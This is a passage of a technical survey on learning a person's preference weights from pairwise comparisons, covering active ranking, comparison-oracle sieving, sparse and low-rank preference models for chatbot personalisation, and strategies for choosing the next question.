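*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies how many answers it takes to rank N options that have d known features. In its model, a person prefers whichever option lies closer to an ideal point. One example is an eye doctor who asks "better or worse?" and finds the right lenses among millions of prescriptions in a few questions. The model includes linear utility as a special case. Because the scale of the weights is arbitrary, k weights count as k − 1 features, so a driver with three objectives corresponds to d = 2.

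The cuts from all the pairs divide the space into regions, and each region corresponds to one possible ranking. For long lists there are about

N^(2d) / (2^d · d!)

regions, far fewer than the N! orders in which one could write down the list. The logarithm of this number, about 2d log₂ N, is the minimum number of questions.

| Routes | Pairs | Minimum questions if any order is possible | Rankings possible with three weights | Minimum questions with three weights |
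|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 22 | 916 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 | 12 million | 24 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,530 | 125 billion | 37 |

Non-negative weights exclude some of these rankings, which lowers the last column slightly.

The learner cannot always get close to this minimum. To confirm a ranking, it needs one comparison for each side of the region, and a region can have as many as N − 1 sides. Jamieson and Nowak construct such a region with two features by placing the options along a parabola. A person whose ideal point lies in it has to answer N − 1 questions, even if the learner guesses the ranking correctly at the start.

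Such regions are rare, however. With 100 routes and three weights, the average region has just under four sides. Jamieson and Nowak therefore analyse the average case, using an algorithm that takes the options in random order and inserts each one into the ranking so far. It asks a question only if the earlier answers don't determine the result. Once 50 routes are in order, the cut from a new pair crosses only about one in 600 of the possible regions. Placing the 51st route therefore takes less than a tenth of a question on average. To rank all N options, the algorithm needs at most a constant times d log N questions on average. In simulations with 100 options and up to 100 features, it never used more than twice the minimum.

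The choice of questions matters a great deal here. Someone who draws pairs at random needs at least about 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs for an even chance of settling the ranking of 100 routes, because the region has at least two sides and the sample has to include the pairs that form them.

The average-case result assumes that the learner knows the features, that every answer agrees with a single ranking, and that all possible rankings are equally likely. If no ranking is more than r times as likely as it would be under equal chances, the average number of questions grows by at most a factor of r. Treating all rankings as equally likely differs from treating all weights as equally likely, because it gives a tiny region of weights the same probability as a large one.

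Jamieson and Nowak also consider a person who repeats the same mistake whenever a question comes up again, so asking again doesn't help. To decide between options i and j, their learner instead compares i with h and h with j, for several third options h that might lie between them, and takes a vote over the results. They tested this on human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were. With two features, the method used 14.5% of the comparisons on average and disagreed with the recorded judgements on 31% of pairs. A two-feature model fitted to all the data still disagreed on 23%, so much of the error came from the model or the judgements rather than from asking fewer questions.

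### Answers that follow from other answers

A driver who wants one good route doesn't need a full ranking. Kane, Lovett and colleagues developed the idea behind the main result for this case in *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017), although they were studying a different problem. They wanted to divide a list of N options, such as restaurants, into those a person likes and those the person dislikes, by asking about single options and about pairs. They define the inference dimension as the smallest number m such that, among any m options, the answers about the others determine whether at least one particular option is liked or disliked. If m is finite, the learner can divide the list with order m log m log N questions.

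*Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* adapts this to finding the best option. Suppose the learner has sorted some options from best to worst as y₁, …, yₘ. Their envelope is the set of all vectors

α₁(y₁ − y₂) + α₂(y₂ − y₃) + … + αₘ₋₁(yₘ₋₁ − yₘ)

in which no α is negative. The inner product of w* with each difference is at least zero, so the same is true of every vector in the envelope. If y₁ − x is in the envelope, then y₁ is at least as good as x, and the learner can discard x without asking about it.

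Take the driver who prefers the motorway (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) to the coast road (0.4, 0.6, 0.9), and the coast road to the back road (0.3, 0.9, 0.5). A valley road scores (0.55, 0.85, 0.15). Subtracting it from the motorway gives

(0.35, −0.35, 0.05) = 0.5 × (0.5, −0.1, −0.7) + 1 × (0.1, −0.3, 0.4),

which is half the difference between motorway and coast road plus the whole difference between coast road and back road. The driver must therefore prefer the motorway to the valley road, although the valley road is much safer. Both answers are necessary. Someone with weights of (0.45, 0.55, 0) also prefers the motorway to the coast road, but would choose the valley road over either.

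A ridge road scoring (0.7, 0.8, 0.3) stays on the list because it ranks above the motorway under some weights that fit both answers, including the driver's own weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

If weights can have either sign, the envelope test finds every option that the sorted order rules out. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, if y₁ − x lies outside the envelope, some weights fit the whole order and still score x above y₁. When weights cannot be negative, the learner can discard more options. Zilberstein and colleagues also discard x if y₁ − x is at least as large on every objective as some vector in the envelope. A small linear program can check this.

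The conic dimension, c, measures how long a sequence can get before its order starts to determine the results of further comparisons. It is the length of the longest sequence of options from the list in which, for every option after the first, the difference between the first option and that one lies outside the envelope of the options before it. The sequence motorway, coast road, back road, valley road does not qualify, because the first three already imply that the valley road ranks below the motorway.

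Limited precision keeps c small. Suppose all scores are whole numbers from 0 to M. A qualifying sequence of c options has c − 1 successive differences, and there are 2^(c−1) ways to choose some of them and add them up. All these sums must be different. If two were equal, solving for the last difference that appears in only one of them would place an option in the envelope of the earlier ones. Each sum is also a vector of k whole numbers between −M(c − 1) and M(c − 1). Therefore

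2^(c−1) ≤ (2M(c − 1) + 1)^k,

and c is at most of order k log(kM). For six objectives scored in whole percentages, c is at most 85, however long the list is.

### Sample, sort, discard, repeat

The sieving algorithm in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* puts each of the N remaining options into a sample with probability 2c/N, so the sample has about 2c members. The person answers enough comparisons to sort the sample. The learner then discards every option, inside or outside the sample, that the envelope shows is no better than the sample's best. It repeats these steps until the number of options left is of order c, then sorts those directly.

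On average, each round removes at least half of the list. To see why, go down the true ranking from best to worst, deciding at random whether each option enters the sample. Call an option unsettled if the sampled options above it do not yet rule it out. Whenever an unsettled option enters the sample, it extends a sequence of the kind that defines c, and such a sequence has at most c members. Each unsettled option enters with probability 2c/N, so the expected number of them is at most

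c ÷ (2c/N) = N/2.

There are about log N rounds, and sorting takes order c log c comparisons in each, so the total is of order

c log c log N.

With a c of 85, sorting a sample of 170 options takes a little over 1,000 comparisons. A list of a million options needs about 13 rounds and 14,000 comparisons, while the simple method of keeping the winner of each comparison needs 999,999. For a list of 1,000 options, the same calculation gives more than 3,000 comparisons, while the simple method needs 999, so the guarantee is only useful for very long lists. The true c may be well below its upper bound, in which case smaller samples would be enough.

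### Few questions, but possibly a lot of computing

The list can be very long when each option is a set of elements. Suppose an employer wants to build a team from 30 applicants and values a team at the sum of its members' values. Each applicant is then an objective, on which a team scores 1 if it includes that person and 0 if it doesn't. There are up to 2³⁰ possible teams, or about a billion.

For k elements, c is of order k log k, and log N is at most of order k. The sieving algorithm therefore finds the best set with order k² log² k questions, whichever sets are allowed. For 30 applicants, k² log² k is about 22,000, ignoring the constant factor.

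The bound on the number of questions holds even when the computation is intractable. If some applicants refuse to work together, finding the most valuable permitted team is NP-hard even when the employer states what each applicant is worth, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The number of questions still grows only slightly faster than k², but the computer may have to search an exponentially long list for options to discard.

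For some families of sets, the paper gives methods that are also fast. If the options are routes on a map and a route's cost is the sum of the costs of its roads, the learner can find the cheapest route with on the order of n³ comparisons, where n is the number of junctions, but it must be able to ask about routes that pass through the same junction twice. Finding the cheapest network that connects every junction takes on the order of k log k comparisons, where k is the number of roads.

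Another method in the paper replaces the random sample with a proof that the person checks. The learner guesses some weights, computes the best option under them, and constructs a chain of at most c options whose order would prove that this option is the best. The person then compares each neighbouring pair in the chain. If every answer agrees with the chain, the learner stops. If an answer disagrees, it gives a cut that excludes the guessed weights, and the learner guesses again. For sets of elements, this can take on the order of k⁵ questions, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the method runs quickly whenever the chain is easy to compute, as it is for assigning n workers to n jobs.

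### Lists that need a question for every option

These bounds are compatible with a theorem of Kane and colleagues, despite an apparent conflict. They prove that with three or more dimensions, some lists require a number of questions proportional to N. Both results hold because of what those lists contain.

Suppose a list has the driver's usual route and sixteen detours. A driver with equal weights prefers the usual route to every detour. Each detour is an improvement only for drivers whose weights fall in one small region of the triangle, and the sixteen regions form a ring around the point of equal weights. Each detour also changes the scores about ten times as much as the one before.

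Comparing two of these detours reveals very little. A driver who dislikes both will choose the smaller one because it does less harm, and a driver who likes the smaller one will also choose it. Only a driver who likes the larger one answers differently, so each question tests a single detour. If the driver has equal weights, the learner has to ask sixteen questions before it can be sure the usual route is best.

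If all the detours had the same scale, comparing two would show which detour's region is closer to the driver's weights. Four such questions would narrow the ring to one detour, and a fifth would compare that detour with the usual route.

The proof by Kane and colleagues relies on the same kind of growth in scale. With sixteen detours, the largest must change the scores about 10¹⁵ times as much as the smallest. Scores in whole percentages allow only about three such steps, so c stays small when precision is limited.

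Lists like this are also unlikely to arise by chance. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* gives a worst-case bound, whereas *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) considers options drawn at random from a reasonably well-behaved distribution. In that setting, the probability that the answers about a sample of m options determine nothing about any of them falls faster than exponentially, roughly as 2^(−m²). *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) uses the same average-case measure to show that large random samples rarely need many questions.

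If the learner can offer mixtures of options, as gambles, the problem disappears for every list. *Generalized comparison trees for point-location problems* (Kane, Lovett and Moran, 2018) lets the learner rescale the two sides of a comparison, which removes the differences in scale. In the ring, the learner would compare a smaller detour with a gamble that gives a small chance of a large detour and otherwise the usual route. To rank a general list, the learner compares two mixtures, each of two options on the list. On the order of k⁴ log k log N such questions are enough. Like dilution in the threshold model, this requires people to value a gamble at the average value of its outcomes.

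Another approach is to accept a small loss. Most of the sixteen detours are so small that choosing the wrong one barely affects the driver. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* gives a version of the method that discards x when y₁ − x comes within ε of the envelope. This version keeps the best option found so far in every later sample, so the losses don't add up over the rounds. If the weights and the score vectors have length at most 1, the final choice is at most ε worse than the best. The corresponding version of c is of order k log(k/ε) for any list, including the ring.

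### From a list to continuous weights

Zilberstein and colleagues apply this approximate version to the original problem, in which the learner may invent options and the goal is to find the weights. They first make a list of non-negative vectors of length 1, spaced so that every such vector is within ε/√2 of one on the list.

Each vector on the list is both an option and a guess at the weights. If w* is also scaled to length 1, the utility w*·x is highest among all options of length 1 when x equals w*. The person's favourite option therefore has the same proportions as their weights. For the driver with weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the favourite is an imaginary route scoring about (0.81, 0.49, 0.32).

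The accuracy of the weights follows from the identity

1 − w*·x = |x − w*|²/2.

The listed option nearest to w* is at most ε/√2 away, so its utility is at most ε²/4 below the maximum. Sieving with a tolerance of ε²/4 can lose up to another ε²/4. The total loss is therefore at most ε²/2, so by the identity the chosen option is within ε of w*.

The list has order (1/ε)^k members, so log N is of order k log(1/ε). When ε is small compared with 1/k, the approximate version of c is of the same order, since using ε²/4 as the tolerance only about doubles the logarithm. Substituting both into c log c log N gives an expected number of questions of order

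k² log²(1/ε) log(k log(1/ε)).

This is more than the minimum for exact answers by a factor of about k log(1/ε), times a further logarithmic factor. In simulations with six objectives, sieving took more than 100 questions at the finer accuracies, while a cutting-plane method took up to about 50. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore combine the two, starting with cutting planes.

The study also uses smaller samples than the theory calls for. With six objectives and ε at 0.05, the general bound on c is 118, which would mean sorting about 236 options in each round. The study's settings correspond to fewer than 30 options. When answers are exact, discarding an option is just as safe with smaller samples, but the proof no longer guarantees that each round halves the list.

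Like bisection, sieving also needs the person to judge very close comparisons. At ε = 0.05, the tolerance of ε²/4 is only about 0.0006.

Bisection still has the better guarantee when the learner can invent options, but sieving also works on a list that someone else supplies, such as the results of simulated transplant policies or outcomes that doctors consider realistic. Sieving's guarantee then covers the loss from choosing an option on that list, but the weights may remain uncertain.

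## What is saved when options or people vary in only a few directions?

In most of these methods, the number of questions grows with k, the number of objectives, which can be large in practice. Many of those questions are unnecessary if the options differ in only a few independent ways, if the person ignores most of the objectives, or if different people's weights are mixtures of a few common patterns. Any one of these conditions can hold without the others. The learner can use scores to work out how the options vary before asking anything, but it needs answers to find out whether people ignore objectives or share patterns.

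### When the options vary in few directions

If the options span only d directions, the learner can write each one as x = Bz, where z has d entries and the k × d matrix B is the same for every option. Then

w*·x = (Bᵀw*)·z,

so the utilities depend on the weights only through the d numbers in Bᵀw*. The overall scale does not affect the choice, which leaves d − 1 ratios to find.

Suppose a navigation program scores routes on 20 objectives, but the scores span only 3 directions. The learner then has to estimate only 2 ratios instead of 19, which takes 14 questions instead of 133 at seven bisection questions per ratio. The part of w* at right angles to the options stays unknown, as it did when every route's scenery score was half its safety score.

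The threshold algorithm of Shao and colleagues also estimates only d − 1 ratios, but it first asks up to k − 1 questions to choose its benchmark from the options that are best on each of the k objectives. These options can all be different even when d is small. Options that vary in two directions can fill a polygon with 20 corners, each the best on a different objective. In the example, choosing the benchmark can take 19 questions, more than finding the ratios.

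The learner could avoid most of these questions by choosing as candidates the d options whose score vectors enclose the largest volume. Every other option is then a combination of these d with multipliers between −1 and 1, because an option that needed a larger multiplier could replace one of the candidates and increase the volume. Since no option has negative utility, the best of the d candidates has at least 1/d of the best option's utility. Choosing among them takes d − 1 questions, or 2 in the example.

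A low d also improves the accuracy guarantee for the version of the algorithm that uses every direction. With 20 objectives, the factor multiplying τ^(1/3) in that guarantee is 1.6 × 10¹⁸ when d is 20 but about 460,000 when d is 3. In the guarantee for the version that drops weak directions, the factor is about 660 for any d. This factor is smaller for every k and d, so a low d reduces the number of questions but doesn't improve the better of the two guarantees.

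A learner can sometimes benefit from low dimension without knowing which directions matter. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues, 2026) allows the utility to be a curved function that changes along only d of k directions. The learner changes all k features of an option by small random amounts, asks which version is better, and keeps the one chosen. Changes in the other directions affect neither the utility nor the answer, so the search behaves as if there were only d features. If every answer is right with probability at least ½ + p, the search takes on the order of d/(p²ε²) comparisons to reach a point where the slope is about ε. If answers become unreliable near ties, the number is on the order of d²/ε⁴. The search finds a good option but does not recover the weights, and the learner must be able to build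 any option it tries.

### When only a few objectives matter

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) gives the example of a phone buyer who may care about price, camera and interface and ignore hundreds of other attributes. This buyer's weights are called sparse because only s of the k weights are above zero. The learner does not know which ones.

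With 1,000 objectives, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose the 5 that matter, so identifying them takes at least 43 yes/no answers. If s of k objectives matter, this minimum grows roughly as s log(k/s). Finding the four ratios between the 5 weights takes another 28 questions, seven for each ratio. If all 1,000 objectives mattered, there would be 999 ratios to find, which would take 6,993 questions.

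A learner that builds its own options can come close to this minimum if answers are exact. It asks the person to compare an option that scores 1 on half of the objectives and 0 on the rest with an option that scores 0 on everything. The person prefers the first option if any objective in that half matters to them, and otherwise reports a tie. Ten halvings isolate one relevant objective, so 50 questions find all five. The method requires non-negative weights, because a positive and a negative weight in the same group could cancel out. It also requires the person to notice every relevant objective, however small its weight.

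One-bit compressed sensing uses questions drawn at random instead. Compressed sensing is a signal-processing technique for reconstructing a signal with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. The one-bit version keeps only the sign of each measurement, as a comparison does. In *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming*, Plan and Vershynin (2011) prove that on the order of s log²(k/s) random measurements are enough for a fixed accuracy. *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (2012) reduces this to s log(k/s) and allows for random errors.

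The 2011 method finds the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values that agrees with every answer, while holding the average utility gap fixed. For non-negative weights that add up to 1, this is the same as maximising the average gap among weights that agree with every answer. When the differences between options are random, the average gap is proportional to the length of the weight vector. Weights of (1, 0, 0, 0) have length 1 and weights of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) have length ½, so the method tends to choose weights concentrated on a few objectives. The error bound shrinks roughly as the fifth root of the number of answers, so halving it takes about 32 times as many answers.

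These results assume Gaussian measurements, which here means that the score differences follow independent normal distributions. Real score differences can be very different. Suppose the two options in every pair differ by exactly +1 or −1 on each objective. Then no number of exact answers can distinguish weights of (1, 0, 0) from (⅔, ⅓, 0), because the first objective always outweighs the second. Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues (2012), in *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements*, show that recovery is still possible for many other distributions if the weights are not extremely sparse, a condition that rules out cases where one objective dominates.

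Yao and colleagues study sparse weights under random errors, such as those in the logistic model. When only s of the k objectives matter, sparsity reduces the mean squared error in the utility gaps predicted from n answers from order k/n to order s log(k/s)/n, and no method can improve on that order. With 5 relevant objectives out of 1,000, s log(k/s) is about 26, so the same accuracy takes about 38 times fewer answers, ignoring constants.

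The method that achieves this rate fits the weights separately for every possible set of s objectives, which would take 8 trillion fits in the example. A practical alternative fits all the weights at once, with a penalty on the sum of their absolute values. The learner has to leave the scale of the weights free, because the penalty has no effect on non-negative weights that must add up to 1. The error of this alternative is of order s log(k)/n if the compared pairs vary enough in the relevant directions. Otherwise, the guaranteed bound on the error is only the square root of that.

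Even the ideal method requires the scores to vary independently within any set of up to 2s objectives. The bound also has large constants. With logistic errors, σ at 1, and weights and score differences of length at most 1, it requires about 3.8 million answers to guarantee a mean squared error of 0.01 in the example. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding how the number of answers grows with k than for estimating how many a real study needs. In the paper's experiments, methods that exploit sparsity predicted preferences better than standard fits did, on both artificial data and comparisons of chatbot replies.

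Whether the weights are sparse also depends on how the objectives are defined. Replacing the objectives with mixtures of them leaves every answer the same, but can turn nonzero weights on 5 of 1,000 objectives into nonzero weights on all 1,000.

### When people share a few patterns

If every driver's weights are a mixture of a typical commuter's and a typical tourist's, the learner has to estimate only one number for each new driver, however many objectives there are. But it first has to learn those two typical sets of weights from many people's answers.

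Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply this idea to chatbots. An existing language model converts each reply into 4,096 numbers, which serve as its scores x. The weights of person u are V·a, where the d columns of V are patterns that everyone shares and a holds that person's d non-negative proportions, which add up to 1. The utility of a reply is then

(V·a)·x = a·(Vᵀx),

so the method in effect learns d objectives as well as the personal weights on them. It fits V and everyone's proportions together by maximum likelihood under the logistic model. For a new person, it keeps V fixed and fits only a. With 643 people and five patterns, the learner has to estimate about 23,000 numbers, compared with 2.6 million if it fitted each person separately.

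Bose and colleagues used three datasets:

- PersonalLLM has simulated people whose tastes are mixtures of ten automatic scoring models. The learner found the patterns from 1,000 people with 45 answers each, then adapted to 1,000 new people with 9 answers each.
- Reddit TL;DR has comparisons of summaries by 40 paid workers. Half of them supplied 100 or 150 answers each for learning the patterns, and the other half supplied 50 each as new people.
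- PRISM has feedback on chatbot conversations from participants in 75 countries. The study used 643 people to learn the patterns and 643 as new people, with fewer than four answers each on average.

The baselines were the original scoring model, one set of weights shared by everyone, and two other personalisation methods. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) later tested LoRe and their own method, VRF, on the same datasets. The table gives the percentage of new people's choices that each method predicted correctly.

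| Dataset | Shared weights (Bose and colleagues) | LoRe (Bose and colleagues) | Shared weights (Lee and colleagues) | LoRe (Lee and colleagues) | VRF (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse tastes | 86.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 95.1 |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 answers | 64.3 | 66.7 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| PRISM | 61.0 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracies, including the ten-point gain on PRISM. They report from correspondence with LoRe's authors that a bug in the data preparation had affected those accuracies. Lee and colleagues used a different language model and retrained all of it, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable. But in their test LoRe did slightly worse than shared weights on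 two of the three datasets.

Eldagla and colleagues split each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation, to measure what the deviation adds. They used 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Their model predicted choices 3 percentage points better than the original scoring model, but removing every personal deviation changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For new people, personal weights fitted to five answers did 1.2 points worse than the shared weights, and fitting to more answers only brought them level. LoRe matched 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of new ones, which suggests that it was memorising the training choices.

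The method finds personal differences when they are large. In simulated data with opposing tastes, a person's own weights predicted their choices 40 points better than another person's did. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. These datasets may still contain real personal tastes that are too weak for the method to detect or that take a form it cannot represent.

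VRF is more accurate than shared weights on all three datasets, by 1.4 points on PRISM. It describes each person by a distribution over possible tastes, which is wider when their answers are few or inconsistent. During training, it gives uncertain predictions less influence. When Lee and colleagues replaced this training rule with the standard one, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.1%, below that of shared weights, so the gain depends on the training rule as well as the personal weights.

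In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method, PReF, on 28 volunteers. The patterns came from simulated people, and each volunteer's weights came from their first 15 comparisons. In the next 15, volunteers preferred the personalised reply to GPT-4o's usual one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The study did not include replies tailored to someone else's weights, so some of this gain may come from tastes the volunteers shared.

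PReF needs several people to judge the same pairs, and few datasets include such overlap. For PRISM, the researchers used language models to simulate the missing people. Using more than about six patterns helped little on PRISM. When Lee and colleagues retested PReF on the most diverse PersonalLLM data, it predicted 94.4% of choices for people it had been trained on but only 81.1% for new people, well below the accuracy of shared weights.

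Sharing patterns across cases has a clearer advantage over treating each case separately. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) ranks thirty chatbots on each of ten kinds of task, where the tasks take the place of people. When each task had few comparisons, its method identified the best chatbots more accurately than separate rankings did. The theory assumes that every task and every pair of chatbots gets a comparable share of the comparisons.

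### People who do not fit the patterns

Suppose a program has learned two patterns, (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.3, 0.7, 0), from drivers who care only about time and safety. A new driver has weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). For this driver, the coast road from the earlier example is worth 0.74, the back road 0.54 and the motorway 0.40. But every mixture of the two patterns gives scenery no weight and ranks the motorway above the coast road. The program will recommend either the motorway, a loss of 0.34, or the back road, a loss of 0.20.

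More answers will not correct this, because they only lead the program to the mixture that fits best. Under the random-error model, the program treats each choice of the coast road as a mistake. It could detect the problem by setting aside some of the driver's answers and checking how well it predicts them. It could then let the weights depart from the patterns, but it would have to ask many of the questions that the patterns were supposed to save.

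Restricting the proportions to non-negative numbers causes a similar problem for people with opposite tastes. If the only pattern rewards formal replies, the model cannot represent someone who dislikes formality, because that would require a negative proportion. In a simulation by Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe with one pattern was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Their own method, which allows negative proportions, reached 89% with one pattern, and LoRe needed two patterns to match it. Non-negative weights are reasonable when everyone agrees that more of an objective is better, but people may not agree on that for a learned pattern.

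### Learning about a population from one or two answers each

People's combined answers can describe the population even when no one answers enough questions to reveal their own weights. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study how much one or two comparisons per person can reveal. They scale each person's weights to length 1 so that everyone counts equally, and they allow negative weights.

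One comparison per person is enough to find the average weights. For each person, the learner draws the difference q = x − y at random, with every direction equally likely. It sums q over the people who prefer x and divides by the total number of people asked. People tend to prefer x when q points in a similar direction to their weights, and the components of q perpendicular to their weights cancel on average. The result is the average weights multiplied by a constant that depends only on k. With three objectives the constant is ¼, so the learner multiplies the result by 4.

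The learner needs on the order of k log(1/δ)/ε² people to estimate the average weights to within ε, however large the population is. The average weights are enough to choose the option with the highest total utility, because the average utility of x is the inner product of x with the average weights.

The average does not show how much people disagree. Suppose half of one group of chatbot users want formal replies and half want casual ones, while half of a second group want long replies and half want short ones. People with opposite weights always give opposite answers, so both groups split evenly on every question.

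Asking each person two questions distinguishes these populations. Let the differences in formality and length be (0.8, 0.6) in one question and (0.8, −0.6) in the other. Each person chooses x both times or y both times if the population is divided over formality, but chooses x once and y once if it is divided over length. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that two questions per person identify the entire distribution of weights, given unlimited people.

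When all weights are non-negative, one question per person is enough in principle to learn how weights are distributed across people. Their proof implies that, from one answer per person, the learner can work out how many more people have any given weights than have the exact opposite weights. If nobody has negative weights, nobody has the opposite weights, so this difference is the number of people with the given weights. For example, with two objectives, time and safety, the learner can ask each person whether they would give up r units of safety for one unit of time, varying r from person to person. The share who accept at each r is the share who value one unit of time more than r units of safety.

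A single question is also enough for weights of either sign if it asks whether the person prefers x by more than some threshold. People with opposite weights then no longer always give opposite answers, since both say no if their preference is weak. The theorem holds for almost every threshold, but the threshold must be the same for everyone and the learner has to know it. The theorem also doesn't give the number of people needed.

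Even when the distribution can be identified in principle, doing so can take an impractical number of people. A distribution can be described by its moments. The first is the average, the second captures the spread and how the weights vary together, and higher ones describe finer details. If each person answers m questions, the number of people needed to estimate the m-th moment grows with the number of objectives, k, as k^(m/2), with the exponent rounded up. If each person answers only two, the proven bound grows as (k + 1)^(3m+2). For the third moment and six objectives, these factors are 36 and about 2 billion, which is a strong reason to ask each person a third question.

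The second moment is enough to penalise options that divide people, for example by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average utility. Choosing a few options so that most people like at least one is harder. The guarantee for this requires 2Bk/ε moments, where B is the largest possible utility and k is the number of objectives. With k = 6, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 120 moments.

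The second moment, the matrix of average products of the weights, can also reveal the patterns that people share. If everyone's weights are mixtures of d independent patterns, this matrix has rank at most d, and its columns are combinations of those patterns. Two answers per person could therefore locate the patterns while revealing little about any individual. However, the learner would have to build questions in every direction, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues leave open what happens when it can't. For replies described by 4,096 numbers, as in LoRe, the bound on the number of people needed for an error of 0.1 is also in the millions.

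## Which comparison should be asked next?

Patterns shared across people narrow down a new person's weights, but the learner still has to choose which questions to ask. Bisection follows a fixed plan and works on one weight at a time. Most practical methods instead use all the answers so far to choose the next question. Finding the best sequence of questions is generally intractable, so these methods look only one question ahead.

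### Cutting through the centre

A cutting-plane method finds a centre of the weight space and builds two options that would tie if the centre were the true weights. The person chooses the option they prefer, the method discards the weights inconsistent with that choice, and the process repeats. Cutting through the centre guards against answers that remove almost nothing. If the centre is the centre of gravity, a classical theorem guarantees that each exact answer removes at least 36% of the remaining volume, however many objectives there are.

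The centre of gravity is hard to compute with many objectives, so many methods use the analytic centre, the point that maximises the product of its distances to the region's sides. For the full triangle, this point weights all objectives equally.

Zilberstein and colleagues build each question by scaling the analytic centre to length 1 and moving a short way from it in opposite directions along a line. The line is at right angles to the centre, so the two options tie if the centre gives the true weights. The learner chooses the line along which the product of distances falls most slowly, because the weights are usually least certain in that direction. The options are 0.3 apart unless that would make a score negative.

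The driver's weights are 0.5 for time, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for scenery. The first comparison could be between routes (0.68, 0.46, 0.57) and (0.46, 0.68, 0.57). The driver picks the first route, so time outweighs safety and half the triangle of possible weights is left. The new centre maximises w₁w₂w₃(w₁ − w₂) and is at about (0.59, 0.16, 0.25). The second comparison is then between routes (0.94, 0.24, 0.24) and (0.83, 0.23, 0.51), which mainly trades time for scenery. The driver picks the faster route, and 21% of the triangle is left.

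Market researchers use a related method, which Toubia, Hauser and Simester published in 2004. As Wei and colleagues describe it, the learner draws an ellipsoid around the weight space, centred on the analytic centre, and finds the two points where the ellipsoid's longest axis leaves the space. It treats these points as the weights of two imaginary customers. For each customer, it finds the available product that customer would value most, considering only products whose utility at the centre is within a set limit. If both products exactly reach the limit, they tie at the centre and the cut passes through it.

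### Why a small region can still be long

The volume of the remaining weight space can shrink towards zero while two possible sets of weights stay far apart. In the earlier fourteen-question search, the first seven questions were all about time. They left only 0.6% of the triangle's area, but in a thin strip 0.54 long, because the remaining weight could still be split in any way between safety and scenery. More questions about time would keep halving the area but barely shorten the strip.

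The polyhedral method is meant to avoid this by cutting across the longest axis. Wei and colleagues explain that it may not succeed because the two products come from separate optimisation problems, so the difference between them need not point along the axis, and successive cuts can be nearly parallel. The ellipsoid also does not give the tightest bound on how far the true weights can be from the centre. The method works well in practice, but nobody has proved that the region always shrinks to a point.

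Their coordinate-wise method decides on the cuts first and then builds the questions. It finds the smallest ball that contains the weight space and makes k − 1 cuts through the ball's centre, all at right angles to one another. The remaining weights lie in one of 2^(k−1) equal pieces of the ball. With at least three objectives, each piece fits inside a new ball whose radius is smaller by a factor of

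√(1 − 1/(k − 1)).

With three objectives, the radius is guaranteed to shrink to at most 0.71 times its previous size after every two questions, so the method needs 4 questions to guarantee halving it. With six objectives, the factor is 0.89 for every five questions, and guaranteeing a halved radius takes 35 questions.

The region often shrinks faster than that. In an example with true weights of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), Wei and colleagues measure distance using only the first two weights, which determine the third. The first ball has a radius of 0.71 and is centred on (0.5, 0.5, 0). The first two questions have score differences of (−0.7, 0.7, 0.08) and (−0.08, 0.08, −0.7). Their answers reduce the radius to 0.45. After two more questions, the radius is about 0.23 and the centre is near (0.28, 0.47, 0.25).

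In Wei and colleagues' experiments with linear utilities, the new method converged about as well as the polyhedral method. Its advantage is the guarantee, though they acknowledge that grouping the cuts may lower the average reduction per question. The analytic-centre method has no such guarantee either, but the learner can check its progress by drawing a box around the remaining weights. If the answers were right and the box's diagonal is at most ε, the weight error is also at most ε.

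### Asking about the worst case

Someone choosing from a known list may not need accurate weights. Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields applied another rule, minimax regret, to auctions in 2004. The maximum regret of an option x is the most that choosing it could cost under any weights still possible:

max w·(y − x), over all remaining weights w and all available options y.

The learner recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. With a fixed list of options, an option's maximum regret always occurs at a corner of the weight space, so the learner only needs to check the corners.

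| Route | Maximum regret before any answer | After the first answer | After the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Coast road | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Back road | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A common way to choose the question is to compare the recommended option with the alternative that gives it its maximum regret. At first the learner recommends the coast road, whose regret is greatest for a driver who cares only about time and would rather take the motorway. The learner asks the driver to compare the two, and the driver picks the motorway. The learner now recommends the motorway, and the back road is the alternative that gives it the most regret. The driver prefers the motorway again, so it is the best of the three and the learner stops, although 30% of the triangle is still possible.

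With three routes, keeping the winner of each comparison would also take two questions. On a longer list, minimax regret lets the learner stop as soon as the worst possible loss is acceptable.

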